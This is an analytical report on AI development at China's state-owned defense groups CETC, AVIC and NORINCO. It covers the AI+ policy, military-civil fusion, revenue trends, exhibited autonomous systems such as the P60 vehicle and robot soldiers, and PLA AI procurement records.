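# AI at China's state-owned defense groups: CETC, AVIC, NORINCO and military-civil fusion

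## The three groups, the AI+ drive and military-civil fusion

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) and China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO) are three of the conglomerates that design and build weapons for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. All three are central state-owned enterprises (SOEs), which belong to the central government rather than to a province or city. Since 2024 the state's shareholding agency has pressed central SOEs to build and use artificial intelligence as part of the national "AI+" policy. China also has a much older policy of joining its civilian and defense economies, called military-civil fusion since 2007. Common ownership does not establish that the AI+ drive feeds the military through that policy, and the public texts support only a weaker claim.

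### What the groups make and who directs them

CETC makes defense electronics such as radar, communications and electronic warfare equipment. It grew out of numbered state research institutes, which still do much of its technical work. The 14th, in Nanjing, specializes in radar, and the 54th, in Shijiazhuang, specializes in communications. CETC's best-known listed subsidiary is Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. AVIC is China's largest arms producer and builds the country's main combat aircraft, including the J-35 stealth fighter. Its fighter works in Shenyang is separately listed on the stock exchange. NORINCO makes tanks, artillery and ammunition, and its listed companies include the tank builder Inner Mongolia First Machinery. Listed subsidiaries are useful to outside researchers because they must publish annual reports, which sometimes show a fall in military orders or prices.

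Each group also has a central AI institute, according to *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探* (王, 2025), a Taiwanese defense researcher's study of how China uses military-civil fusion to promote military AI. AVIC founded its institute in 2021 to lead AI work in the aviation industry, including perception and control for unmanned systems. CETC's followed in December 2021 and covers intelligent platforms, machine perception and unmanned systems. NORINCO's dates from January 2022 and works on four-legged robots, swarms and autonomy. Four other Chinese defense groups set up similar institutes by July 2022. All seven institutes were in place about two years before the AI+ drive began, so the drive cannot explain why the defense groups took up AI, though it may have brought them money or urgency since.

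Three authorities direct the groups. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), a ministry-level body under China's cabinet, the State Council, acts as their shareholder. According to Geopolitechs' *China's top SOE supervisor*, SASAC checks that state assets keep their value, evaluates the companies' performance, and can appoint and dismiss senior managers. At the largest central state-owned enterprises, including these three, the Communist Party's Organization Department chooses the top leaders. The PLA is the main customer and buys through its Equipment Development Department. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense regulates the arms industry. An instruction from SASAC to use more AI therefore reaches the same managers who take orders from the PLA, but it comes from an agency responsible for the value and performance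 of state companies.

### Revenues and removals

Two research institutes published figures on the Chinese arms industry in late 2026 that appear to disagree. On November 5, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London released an analysis by Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens. *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), an article about the analysis in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reports that four of seven large state groups had lost defense revenue, although Chinese defense spending had grown by 32 percent in real terms over five years. NORINCO's defense revenue fell by 10 percent between 2021 and 2025, while AVIC's rose by 18 percent. CETC's revenue also rose sharply, but IISS attributes most of the increase to CETC's 2021 takeover of the telecommunications group Potevio, so it is a poor measure of demand for CETC's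 weapons.

A month later the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described a recovery. VnExpress' *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch* (2026) reports that the eight Chinese companies in SIPRI's ranking of the world's 100 largest arms producers earned $98 billion from arms in 2025, up 3.2 percent. AVIC grew, and the engine maker AECC was the only large Chinese arms company to shrink, which implies that NORINCO and CETC did not shrink.

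The difference comes mostly from the years compared and the measures used. IISS compares 2025 with 2021, in yuan at 2015 prices, and works from financial statements and estimates of the military share of sales. SIPRI compares 2025 with 2024 and counts sales of military goods and services to military customers at home and abroad. Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026) notes that SIPRI's amounts are in 2025 dollars, with growth adjusted for inflation. The eight Chinese companies' combined revenue fell 10 percent in 2024, by SIPRI's earlier count. If SIPRI's growth figure for 2025 covers the same eight companies, their revenue that year was still about 7 percent below its 2023 level.

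NORINCO's figures are harder to reconcile. Its arms revenue fell 31 percent in 2024, to $14 billion, according to SIPRI data reported by the Taipei Times (2025). That drop is consistent with a 10 percent decline over four years only if revenue rose steeply in the other years or the two institutes estimate the group's military sales differently. Rzeczpospolita cites a third ranking, by the trade publication Defense News, which placed AVIC seventh in the world with defense revenue of $32.2 billion.

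China's recovery was also slow by regional standards. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026) put growth across Asia and Oceania at 7.0 percent, driven by Japanese and South Korean companies. The eight Chinese companies earned about two thirds of the region's $146 billion total.

Lower revenue does not necessarily mean fewer weapons, because the same number of deliveries now brings in less money. Chinese suppliers of major systems long had no competitors and charged the PLA their costs plus 5 percent, so a more expensive product earned a larger profit. In 2019 the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, introduced new rules for setting and negotiating prices, and the PLA began to use tenders and competitive negotiation more widely. A NORINCO subsidiary, China North Communications Technology, linked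 its drop in revenue to the new rules.

The other brake was the campaign against corruption, which reached all three groups:

- **NORINCO.** Prosecutors charged its former head Yin Jiaxu with bribery in April 2021, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #2* (2025). Another former head, Liu Shiquan, lost his seat in the state's main political advisory body in March 2024.
- **AVIC.** The Communist Party expelled its former head Tan Ruisong in February 2025. Eye on China's *No One Left Behind* dates the dismissal of a later head to February 2026, when China's legislature was expelling senior defense-industry officials.
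- **CETC.** The authorities found its vice-president He Wenzhong guilty of taking bribes and benefits worth 289 million yuan, or $40.5 million.

According to Eye on China, three successive chiefs of the PLA's armaments apparatus, which buys the groups' weapons, have also fallen. In August 2026 a former deputy head of the defense-industry regulator was sentenced for bribery. SIPRI's researchers say the corruption cases led the PLA to postpone or cancel contracts in 2024. Leadership changes at NORINCO led to government reviews and project delays, and AVIC delivered military aircraft more slowly. By December 2026 Xiao Liang of SIPRI judged that most of the big groups had finished replacing their managers and could proceed with advanced weapons, though delays were still likely in some missile programs.

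None of these totals separates AI from other military sales. A group's revenue can fall while its AI work grows, and the reverse.

### The AI+ drive

SASAC opened the drive in February 2024 with a meeting on AI for central SOEs, and Premier Li Qiang put an "AI+" initiative into the government's annual work report the following month. According to 王, China's leaders backed the drive because they saw the country as weak at inventing things from scratch and hoped to compensate with a very large number of applications across every industry.

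In October 2024 SASAC began a training program for leaders, technical experts and personnel managers at central SOEs. According to Geopolitechs' account of the opening, SASAC's director, Zhang Yuzhuo, told the companies to raise research spending on AI and to find more "scenarios", meaning concrete tasks in their own operations where they could use it. He also asked them to control the risks and work more closely with leading AI firms. Managers from five companies, none of them a defense group, spoke about their experience: two telecommunications operators, a steelmaker, a steel research institute and the conglomerate China Merchants.

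The government's AI push accelerated in early 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large model (the usual Chinese term for an AI model trained on broad data) that performed well at low cost, and the government encouraged local authorities and state companies to adopt it. In February SASAC convened the central SOEs again and asked them to prioritize AI in their plans for 2026 to 2030. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced a venture capital fund of 1 trillion yuan, about $138 billion, for AI, quantum technology and hydrogen storage. In the summer SASAC issued a first list of 40 "strategic high-value" scenarios for central SOEs. In August the State Council published its opinions on AI+, which extended the policy from state companies to the wider economy and society.

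The drive covers the defense groups because they are central SOEs. Their inclusion does not show whether the AI they build in response runs a factory, drafts office documents or guides a drone.

### From civil-military integration to an "integrated national strategic system"

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian and defense economies since the end of the Mao era. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how the policy developed. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration, under which military-linked state companies were to make civilian and dual-use goods. This was meant to help the civilian economy and make an inefficient defense sector more productive. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion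 in 2007. Xi Jinping took it up on becoming party leader in 2012 and later made it a national strategy. Under Xi, transfers between the two economies are meant to run both ways, with particular stress on bringing civilian technology into the armed forces.

McFaul and colleagues identify two ways fusion is supposed to help the PLA. Closer ties between the sectors should let technology pass from civilian laboratories and companies to military users, and lower barriers to military contracts should expose the old defense groups to competition. The second aim is awkward for CETC, AVIC and NORINCO, which help carry out the policy but are also the incumbents it was designed to challenge. A decade of procurement reform has had mixed results.

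According to 王, the Equipment Development Department runs a program called Huiyan ("discerning eye"), in principle twice a year, that invites universities, institutes and private companies to submit inventions. It pays up to 2 million yuan for a technology that still needs work and up to 10 million for one that could enter equipment within one to three years. The defense groups also gain access to civilian technology by investing in companies. CETC's 29th Research Institute has used share purchases and acquisitions to cover the whole supply chain for drones, with a wholly owned subsidiary for military products and minority stakes in companies that sell to civilians.

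Learned societies act as go-betweens for the military and industry. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control, founded in 2012, has more than 13,000 individual members and is chaired by a PLA unit responsible for air force communications networks. NORINCO was among the sponsors of its first conference in 2013. Private companies sit on its council beside PLA units and defense research institutes, and 王 infers that these companies learn early what the military wants to buy. That is plausible, though at least one of the companies listed as private, Datang Liancheng, belongs to a state-owned telecommunications group.

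The phrase military-civil fusion has become less common in official Chinese publications. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear and find the underlying goals unchanged. One likely reason is foreign attention, since from 2020 the US government cited the policy when it restricted Chinese companies and students. Xi's report to the 2022 party congress instead uses the phrase "integrated national strategic system", along with related capabilities. This phrase is broader because it implies that the state plans economic, technological and military strength together from the start, whereas fusion, in its narrower sense, concerns exchanges between the military and civilian sectors. Searching only for the old term would give the false impression that the policy had lapsed.

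Military planners call the AI part of this effort "intelligentization," which means building AI and related technologies into the PLA for future wars. 王 groups the PLA's current work under intelligence analysis, communications, command and control, and unmanned combat, with command and control drawing the most attention.

### What the policy texts say of the link

In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council had already called for stronger military-civil fusion in AI, for use in command decisions, military simulation and defense equipment.

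The AI+ documents contain less about defense. The State Council's opinions of August 2025 set out six fields for AI, none of which is defense: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Zhang's instructions at the SASAC training program concerned industrial strength, talent and risk. The only phrase that comes close to mentioning defense is a call for central SOEs to set an example in "security support", which could just as easily refer to energy supplies or computer networks.

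The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, address AI+ and military-civil fusion separately. One passage calls for full implementation of AI+ and ties it to industry, culture, welfare and social governance. The chapter on the armed forces calls for unmanned and intelligent combat forces and a stronger integrated national strategic system. It also calls for combining "new quality productive forces", the party's term for growth based on advanced technology, with "new quality combat capabilities" so that each advances the other. SASAC describes AI at central SOEs as a source of new quality productive forces. Together, these texts can be read as linking AI+ to combat capabilities through productive forces, but none of them states the full link, and the terms are broad enough to cover batteries and shipbuilding as well as AI.

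Analysts who connect the AI+ drive to military power therefore rely mostly on overlaps between the two. SASAC is the defense groups' shareholder, and the PLA is their customer. The groups' AI institutes work on unmanned systems with evident military uses. The groups also share suppliers with the armed forces. According to 王, Yuanting Technology, a private company that sells military large models, has the PLA's army, navy and air force as customers, as well as CETC and NORINCO. These overlaps show that models could pass from the AI+ drive to the military, but not that any particular model built to meet a SASAC target has done so.

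There are also reasons to expect friction. Military data is secret and specialized, so private companies cannot easily obtain it, let alone clean and label it for training. 王 adds that the old defense groups are large and territorial, which makes them a poor fit for small AI companies that work by trial and error. 王 also judges that the groups' AI research so far follows the needs of conventional weapons production.

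In 2020 the US State Department called military-civil fusion an aggressive national strategy to give China the most technologically advanced military in the world, and said its methods included theft. The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress describe fusion as the way Beijing builds its integrated national strategic system. On this view, any capable Chinese technology company is a potential military supplier, whatever it says about itself. China's foreign ministry has responded that coordinating military and civilian resources is normal, that the United States does it too, and that Washington misrepresents the policy to justify restrictions on Chinese companies and researchers.

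The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Beijing does not deny that it wants civilian technology to serve the armed forces. Other countries want the same, but that has no bearing on how well China manages it. The effect of the fusion policy is still disputed. McFaul and colleagues found many newer companies selling AI to the PLA alongside the established state groups, but could not tell whether the policy was the reason.

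## What the companies announce and exhibit

Company announcements are the most plentiful public evidence of the three groups' AI work. They often name a partner or intended user, so they are fairly good evidence of what a group wants to build and with whom. They are poor evidence of how well a product works or whether the PLA has bought it, because companies choose what to show and seldom publish test results. News reports can also exaggerate modest claims, as happened with two stories about DeepSeek's models, one about AVIC's fighter designers and the other about a vehicle NORINCO exhibited at an arms fair.

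### CETC's models, robots and drone swarms

A CETC subsidiary launched a generative AI model called Xiaoke in Beijing on June 9, 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to TechNode, the subsidiary designed it to help with decisions and support "special scenarios". That phrase is vague enough to include military tasks, but TechNode describes the intended users as government bodies and companies that were digitizing their work. Like the groups' AI institutes, Xiaoke predates the AI+ drive.

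A second subsidiary, CETC Digital Technology, described its large-model business in an answer to investors on December 31, 2024. According to Moomoo's *CETC Digital Technology (600850.SH)*, the company said it already had products in aviation manufacturing and "edge inference", which means running a model on or near the device that needs its output instead of in a distant data center. It also reported orders for consulting and for building computing centers. It did not name the aircraft manufacturer, which could be AVIC or the civilian planemaker COMAC. Edge inference would suit a drone that has lost its radio link or a camera on an assembly line. Listed companies also have a reason to tell investors that they are active in AI.

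CETC's 21st Research Institute showed two of its robots at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Centaur has two arms and moves on a combination of wheels and legs, and Piaoqi, or "Cavalier", is a patrol robot. Shanghai Municipal Government's *From firefighting to patrol* (2025) presents them as robots for real-world use, such as fighting fires. A year later the institute and NORINCO both exhibited security robots and robot dogs at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. According to *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (Feng, 2026), these carry cameras, patrol on their own, make basic decisions and could replace human patrols at power plants and other large industrial sites. The exhibitors were selling them for that purpose, though they could probably patrol an air base too.

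CETC's most famous demonstration is much older than its large models. In June 2017 the company announced that it had flown 119 small fixed-wing drones as a swarm, up from 67 the year before. The drones took off by catapult, gathered in the air and flew in formation. In 2020 one of CETC's institutes released footage of small attack drones launching from tubes on a truck and under a helicopter, which is closer to how an army would use them. Such footage shows that the drones can launch and fly together, but not how the swarm would cope with jamming or whether the drones could pick targets without an operator.

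### DeepSeek at AVIC's fighter design institute

AVIC's best-known AI claim comes from Wang Yongqing, a lead designer at its Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute. NDTV's *China Using DeepSeek's AI Model To Develop Advanced Warplanes* (2025), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Wang's team had begun to use DeepSeek's technology in its work on advanced warplanes. Wang said the technology had "already shown promising potential for application" and offered new ideas for aerospace research. The team was studying how large language models could solve practical problems. AI was also freeing researchers from tedious review work for more critical tasks.

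Wang's claim is about early use in an engineering office. NDTV, however, opens its article by saying that China is using DeepSeek to design new warplanes, and later mentions that Wang's institute is responsible for the J-35 stealth fighter. Readers could easily conclude that DeepSeek produced the J-35, which Wang did not say.

The dates also rule out a role for DeepSeek's models in the J-35's original development. The jet made its public debut about two years before the December 2026 airshow in Zhuhai, according to a Reuters preview of the show published by AsiaOne, *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026). DeepSeek released R1 two months after that debut, on January 20, 2025. The company was founded in 2023, while the FC-31, the prototype from which AVIC developed the J-35, first flew in 2012. DeepSeek's models could still play some part in upgrades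 to the J-35 or in the design of a successor.

Wang's remark about review work is the most specific part of the statement, and it fits what language models do well, such as searching technical documents, comparing a draft with a standard and writing code. Engineers calculate airflow and structural loads with specialized simulation software, and Wang does not suggest that DeepSeek has replaced it.

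### AVIC's uncrewed fighter and humanoid robot

AVIC's public claims about autonomy concern other machines. Before the Zhuhai show, industry reports said the company would display a light fighter in crewed and uncrewed versions. AsiaOne describes it as a cheaper alternative to China's J-20 and J-35 stealth fighters, probably aimed at export customers such as Pakistan. The uncrewed version need not be very autonomous, since a pilot on the ground could fly it.

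AVIC gave more detail about a humanoid robot, Fengxing-001, which it has been developing since 2024 and showed at the Beijing robot conference in August 2026. The robot is about 1.8 meters tall and weighs 80 kilograms. AVIC intends it for aircraft factories, ground maintenance and loading missiles onto planes. Company staff told Feng that two or three of the robots could load a missile, a job that normally takes four to six people.

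AVIC's own figures make it hard to believe that the robots on display could lift an air-to-air missile. Each can handle up to 15 kilograms, so three could manage 45 kilograms together, but even a short-range air-to-air missile typically weighs 80 kilograms or more. The robots would need a hoist or loading cart to do the lifting, or a much stronger design.

AVIC is also testing the robot as a pilot. Turning an old aircraft into a drone normally requires replacing much of its wiring and onboard computing. AVIC's staff said that a version of the robot without its lower body could sit in the cockpit instead, at a tenth of the cost. AVIC has said plainly, as companies rarely do about their tests, that the robot has so far operated an aircraft only in simulation, in response to instructions.

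### The P60, or CS/VP16B

NORINCO's most widely reported AI product is a military vehicle that Reuters called the Norinco P60. In an investigation that TechCentral republished in October 2025, Reuters reported that NORINCO had unveiled the vehicle in February, and that it was "powered by DeepSeek" and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers per hour. Communist Party officials had praised the P60 in press statements as an early sign of how China was using AI to catch up with the United States. NORINCO and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military AI.

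The name P60 comes from Landship, a private company in Chongqing that makes self-driving software. Zhang Dezhao and other specialists from Tsinghua University founded it in 2012. Three years later the same team founded IDriverPlus, which develops self-driving systems for civilian use, and both firms sell products under the Xingji brand. According to Asia Times, Landship announced on February 27, 2025 that it had put DeepSeek into a military vehicle called the Xingji P60. The company said it had shown the vehicle the week before at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Online footage from the fair shows the vehicle on NORINCO's stand under the name CS/VP16B.

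The specifications are further evidence that the P60 and the CS/VP16B are almost certainly the same vehicle. Army Recognition's *China expands its Lynx family with the new CS/VP16B* describes the vehicle on the stand as a six-wheeled hybrid that weighs 2,400 kilograms when equipped for combat and carries up to 1,000 kilograms of supplies or two wounded soldiers. It can drive itself at up to 50 kilometers per hour, the speed Reuters gives for the P60, or an operator can control it by radio from up to 2 kilometers away. Army Recognition's description from the fair does not mention DeepSeek.

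The vehicle is much older than R1. In October 2021 NORINCO released a video of uncrewed CS/VP16Bs carrying mortars, rockets and missiles, steered by people in PLA uniforms with handheld controllers. Cranny-Evans's *China displays family of unmanned Lynx high-mobility vehicles* credits the family jointly to NORINCO and China South Industries Group, another state-owned arms maker. China South had exhibited similar eight-wheeled vehicles at Zhuhai in 2016, but Shephard Media could not identify the chassis manufacturer in its report *Zhuhai 2016*.

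ArmsNet's *CS/VP4 Chinese 6x6 All-Terrain Vehicle (ATV)*, an entry in an anonymous database, names the Chongqing firm China Jialing as the vehicle's likely developer and calls it a NORINCO subsidiary. Jialing belonged to China South for years, so the database probably has the wrong parent company even if it has the right factory. A place on NORINCO's stand does not identify the builder either, because the export company that uses the NORINCO name also sells China South's products. The public evidence shows that NORINCO marketed the vehicle, but not which of the two groups built it.

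Landship says the P60 combines its own civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek's models. The claim is plausible. In the video that Cranny-Evans described in 2021, soldiers drove the vehicle by remote control. The 2025 version could drive itself, so someone had probably added self-driving software in between. In October 2024, Landship's sister firm, IDriverPlus, agreed to develop uncrewed all-terrain rescue vehicles with a NORINCO unit in Harbin. That agreement does not cover the CS/VP16B, but it shows that the two sides were already working together. TechCentral also describes Landship as a company that integrates AI into military vehicles, including NORINCO's.

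The fullest source on what the language model does is Landship's *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), a white paper on military uses of DeepSeek that was circulating by February 11, 2025, six days before the arms fair opened. Most of it lists things that DeepSeek "can" do, such as choosing targets for drones, planning battles and improving aircraft shapes, without describing any tests. It doesn't mention NORINCO or the P60.

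The white paper ends with a schedule. For March 2025, Landship planned to get R1 running on MDC, Huawei's onboard computer for self-driving vehicles, and to demonstrate language understanding and decision support. In April it planned to add Janus-Pro 7B, a DeepSeek model that can interpret images. Later goals included a driverless off-road vehicle, a quadcopter that could spot camouflaged targets, and a system that would take orders in ordinary language and break them into tasks. In the white paper, the schedule is Landship's own research plan, although Asia Times describes it as Huawei's goals.

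The schedule makes it doubtful that the vehicle ran on DeepSeek in Abu Dhabi. R1 had been out for four weeks when the fair opened, and Landship's first demonstration on Huawei's computer was not due until the following month. The company may have moved faster than planned, or run a smaller model on other hardware. It may also have exhibited the vehicle first and added DeepSeek afterward; its announcement came on February 27, six days after the fair closed.

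The planned speeds also suggest that DeepSeek was not meant to steer the vehicle. Landship's target was five outputs a second for R1 and one a second for the image model. At 50 kilometers per hour, a vehicle covers almost 3 meters between outputs at the faster rate and about 14 meters at the slower one, which is a long way to travel over rough ground without a correction. Landship planned to pair a network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands with a model that interprets images and text for the driverless vehicle. In such designs, the first network usually drives, while the slower model interprets unusual scenes or instructions. "Powered by DeepSeek" therefore probably overstates the language model's role. If it was on board at all, it most likely turned a soldier's request into a task for the driving software.

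In its white paper, Landship acknowledges that commanders may not trust a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that the technology is not yet reliable enough for electronic interference and bad weather. It also asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon hit the wrong people. The document is best read as a sales brochure, because Landship uses the last pages to invite partners to work with it on off-road driving, target recognition and swarms.

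Later accounts were less careful. Reuters cited the white paper for the claim that Landship's technology can rapidly identify targets in satellite images, but the paper offers no evidence that anyone had tried this, and R1 handles only text. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* drew on the Reuters story and used the CS/VP16B as an example of a vehicle that could carry DeepSeek. Its description of the vehicle using the model to help sort images and plan routes is the writer's extrapolation, not a report of anything NORINCO showed.

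The case is still good evidence of military-civil fusion, because engineers from a civilian self-driving business adapted their software for a military vehicle that a state arms company then offered for export. Huawei's role is less certain. Landship said that Huawei's MDC team helped draft the white paper, and IDriverPlus had agreed in 2022 to use Huawei's AI chips, but Huawei declined to comment to Reuters on military use of its chips. DeepSeek may have played no part, because anyone can download R1 and run it without the company's help. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military, but the P60 is not evidence of that. Landship's white paper does not mention the AI+ drive either.

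### Robot soldiers and uncrewed vehicles at Zhuhai

China's largest airshow opened in Zhuhai on December 7, 2026. *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (Li, 2026), published on the PLA's English-language news site, reports that the weapons hall held more than 460 items, over 30 percent of them new or upgraded. Uncrewed systems were more prominent than before.

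NORINCO attracted the most attention with a humanoid robot soldier, which it unveiled four days before the opening. State television showed the robot at a weapons test site in camouflage colors and a helmet. It crawled and crouched to direct a four-legged "robot wolf" forward, according to *中国人形机器兵亮相航展 展现无人化作战新力量* (2026), a Chinese news report on the footage. Another robot wolf was built to carry explosives to a target and blow itself up. *"포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the humanoid worked with three robot wolves on a mock battlefield and that developers have made prototypes for engineering troops, chemical defense and reconnaissance. It is unknown whether any combat unit has received one.

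The footage does not show how much of the robot's behavior is autonomous. In August 2026 NORINCO had announced another humanoid, Fuxi, for reconnaissance, patrols and dangerous work. People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026) describes a system that lets a human operator control Fuxi's movements remotely in real time. If the robot soldier works the same way, two operators may have staged its signal to the robot wolf. The balance and joint control needed to crawl are real engineering achievements, but they do not show that the robot can make battlefield decisions.

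A stronger claim of autonomy concerned an uncrewed tracked vehicle that carries dozens of small loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Legal Daily's *采用新能源动力、可联网智能作战，细看航展"无人军团"* (2026), a China News Service story based on videos from the organizers, says the munitions can search for and attack targets on their own more than 10 kilometers away. The story does not describe a test or name the manufacturer. Some of the other vehicles in the videos carried NORINCO's Red Arrow 12 anti-tank missiles, which suggests but does not prove that the group was involved.

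Many of the new ground vehicles in the same story run on electric or hybrid power, which makes them smaller, quieter and harder to detect by their heat. This is a clearer example of civilian technology in military use, though it has little to do with AI. Wang Liyu, a commentator the news service interviewed, said it was natural to borrow the technology from China's mature electric car industry.

A week before the opening, China announced export restrictions on legged robots, which could limit foreign orders for NORINCO's humanoid and its robot wolves. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the state-owned Global Times that humanoid robots could do battlefield logistics or be converted into lethal weapons, and that China was worried about such conversions.

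NORINCO prominently displayed its VU-T10, an 11-ton uncrewed tracked vehicle, at the Abu Dhabi fair in 2023. Shephard Media's *IDEX 2023* reported a 30-millimeter cannon, optional anti-tank missiles and a claimed top speed of 60 kilometers per hour. NORINCO showed the vehicle again at Zhuhai in 2024 and later posted footage of it firing its cannon, but Mandal noted in *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials* that the company did not give the results. The vehicle comes with a remote control station, so a person may well have aimed the gun.

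Combining such machines into a working force is even harder. The organizers at Zhuhai planned mock helicopter assaults and counter-drone attacks to show that the PLA can do it. Collin Koh, a security scholar in Singapore, told Reuters that the show was largely a strategic signal and that "integration is the unknown" for a military without modern combat experience.

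## What military procurement records show

The PLA advertises many of its smaller purchases on a public website, probably in part to reach companies that have never sold to it. A military unit describes what it wants and invites bids in a request for proposal, then names the winner and usually the price in an award notice. Award notices are better evidence than exhibits of what the PLA buys from CETC, AVIC and NORINCO because they record a customer's decision, but they do not show whether the product arrived or worked.

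### How CSET counted AI contracts

For a September 2025 CSET study, McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. Most announced the winner of a tender, and the rest announced purchases from a single supplier without competition. The researchers searched procurement notices for a long list of Chinese AI terms, then sorted the results both by the words in each project's title and by using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to apply their definition. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided.

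The definition excludes medical systems but includes anything that may involve AI, such as drones, data processing and hardware that could run AI software. The words "software", "server" and "simulation" in a title counted in favor of including a notice, so some of these contracts may involve little machine learning. The filter may also have missed some of CETC's work, because the words that counted against a notice included "communication" and the character for electricity, which also occurs in the Chinese words for "electronic" and "electromagnetic". A human reviewer could correct such a mistake only if the AI model and the word list gave different results.

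The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent company wherever the subsidiary named its parent, then looked more closely at the 338 organizations that won two or more. They sorted these suppliers into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. The defense groups' own research institutes count as state-owned enterprises.

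### CETC's, NORINCO's and AVIC's contracts

CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned enterprise and about 3 percent of the dataset. Only the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of state research institutes, won more, with 92. NORINCO ranked third among state-owned enterprises, behind the missile and space group CASC. NORINCO and AVIC each won at least 26 contracts. McFaul and colleagues describe several of CETC's contracts but none of NORINCO's or AVIC's, so their study does not identify which AI-related products those two groups sell to the PLA.

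CETC's 54th Research Institute, which specializes in communications, won seven contracts. One was for a system that simulates the control of a medium-range drone. Another was for a software module that fuses data from different sources into a single picture.

The Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, CETC's 28th institute and separate from its radar institute in the same city, won five contracts. The PLA paid it $5.1 million for an information system to collect and use big data, and $1.5 million for the integration and common modules of a big-data application. Both contract titles refer only to "a certain" project, a common way to keep a purchase's purpose out of a public notice. The institute calls itself China's first for command automation and sells products that it says help with military decisions, so the two systems may well support commanders.

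Research institutes that belong to state-owned enterprises won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, which is roughly 30 percent of the contracts awarded to state-owned enterprises but more than half the money. The larger public AI contracts therefore tend to go to the groups' institutes rather than their factories or listed companies.

### Who gets the money and who gets the contracts

State-owned enterprises took most of the disclosed money, while nontraditional vendors won the most contracts.

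| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The number of state contracts is estimated from the average contract price and the share of contracts without a price. State-owned enterprises received about 63 percent of the $387.1 million that went to the 338 suppliers. The other $148.4 million in the dataset went to organizations that won only one contract each. McFaul and colleagues did not classify these organizations, so the state companies' share of the full $535.5 million could be anywhere from 45 to 73 percent.

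In the study's data, CETC won 90 of its 155 bids, or 58 percent, compared with 63 percent for state-owned enterprises as a whole and 61 percent each for nontraditional vendors and research institutions. McFaul and colleagues argue that these similar rates challenge the view that state companies face little competition.

All of these rates are too high, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders. If ten companies compete for a contract, the notice leaves out seven of the losers. Purchases from a single supplier also raise the rates, because they add wins but no losses. The comparison covers only suppliers that won at least twice, which excludes nearly 2,000 bidders that never won. If most of those were small private companies, a newcomer's real chances are much worse than 61 percent.

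The PLA's public AI purchases grew from 2023 to 2024. It published 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study reports 16 percent. The comparison starts in May because records for the first four months of 2023 are incomplete. The disclosed value rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

### Sichuan Tengden and the newer suppliers

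Two thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and most are small. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. PIESAT, a satellite-data company that lists CETC among its partners, sold the PLA a data-analysis and AI system for $572,622.

McFaul and colleagues cite the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, as an example of military-civil fusion working as Beijing intends. Before starting the company in 2016, its founder was a deputy director and deputy chief engineer at AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute and helped design the J-10 and FC-1 fighters. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi soon invested heavily in it. Tengden later sold its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.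 The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

Military-civil fusion can create competitors to the old defense groups. Tengden, for example, competes with AVIC in combat drones. It is a weaker example of civilian technology reaching the military, because its founder's expertise came from AVIC and much of its money came from local governments.

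### What the PLA asks for

Requests for proposal contain more detail than award notices, which include little about what a product is supposed to do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, found with the same combination of search terms and AI classification. It focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

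The PLA often requests software that combines data from many sensors and helps officers decide what to do. It hopes this software will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officer corps. Some requests are for systems that would follow news and social media to predict unrest or political crises. Others are for tools to recognize targets in satellite and drone images, detect submarines in sonar data or track satellites in orbit. Probasco and colleagues noticed a particular interest in countering American strengths at sea and in space. They also found requests for tools to make and detect deepfakes, and for cameras that recognize faces at military bases.

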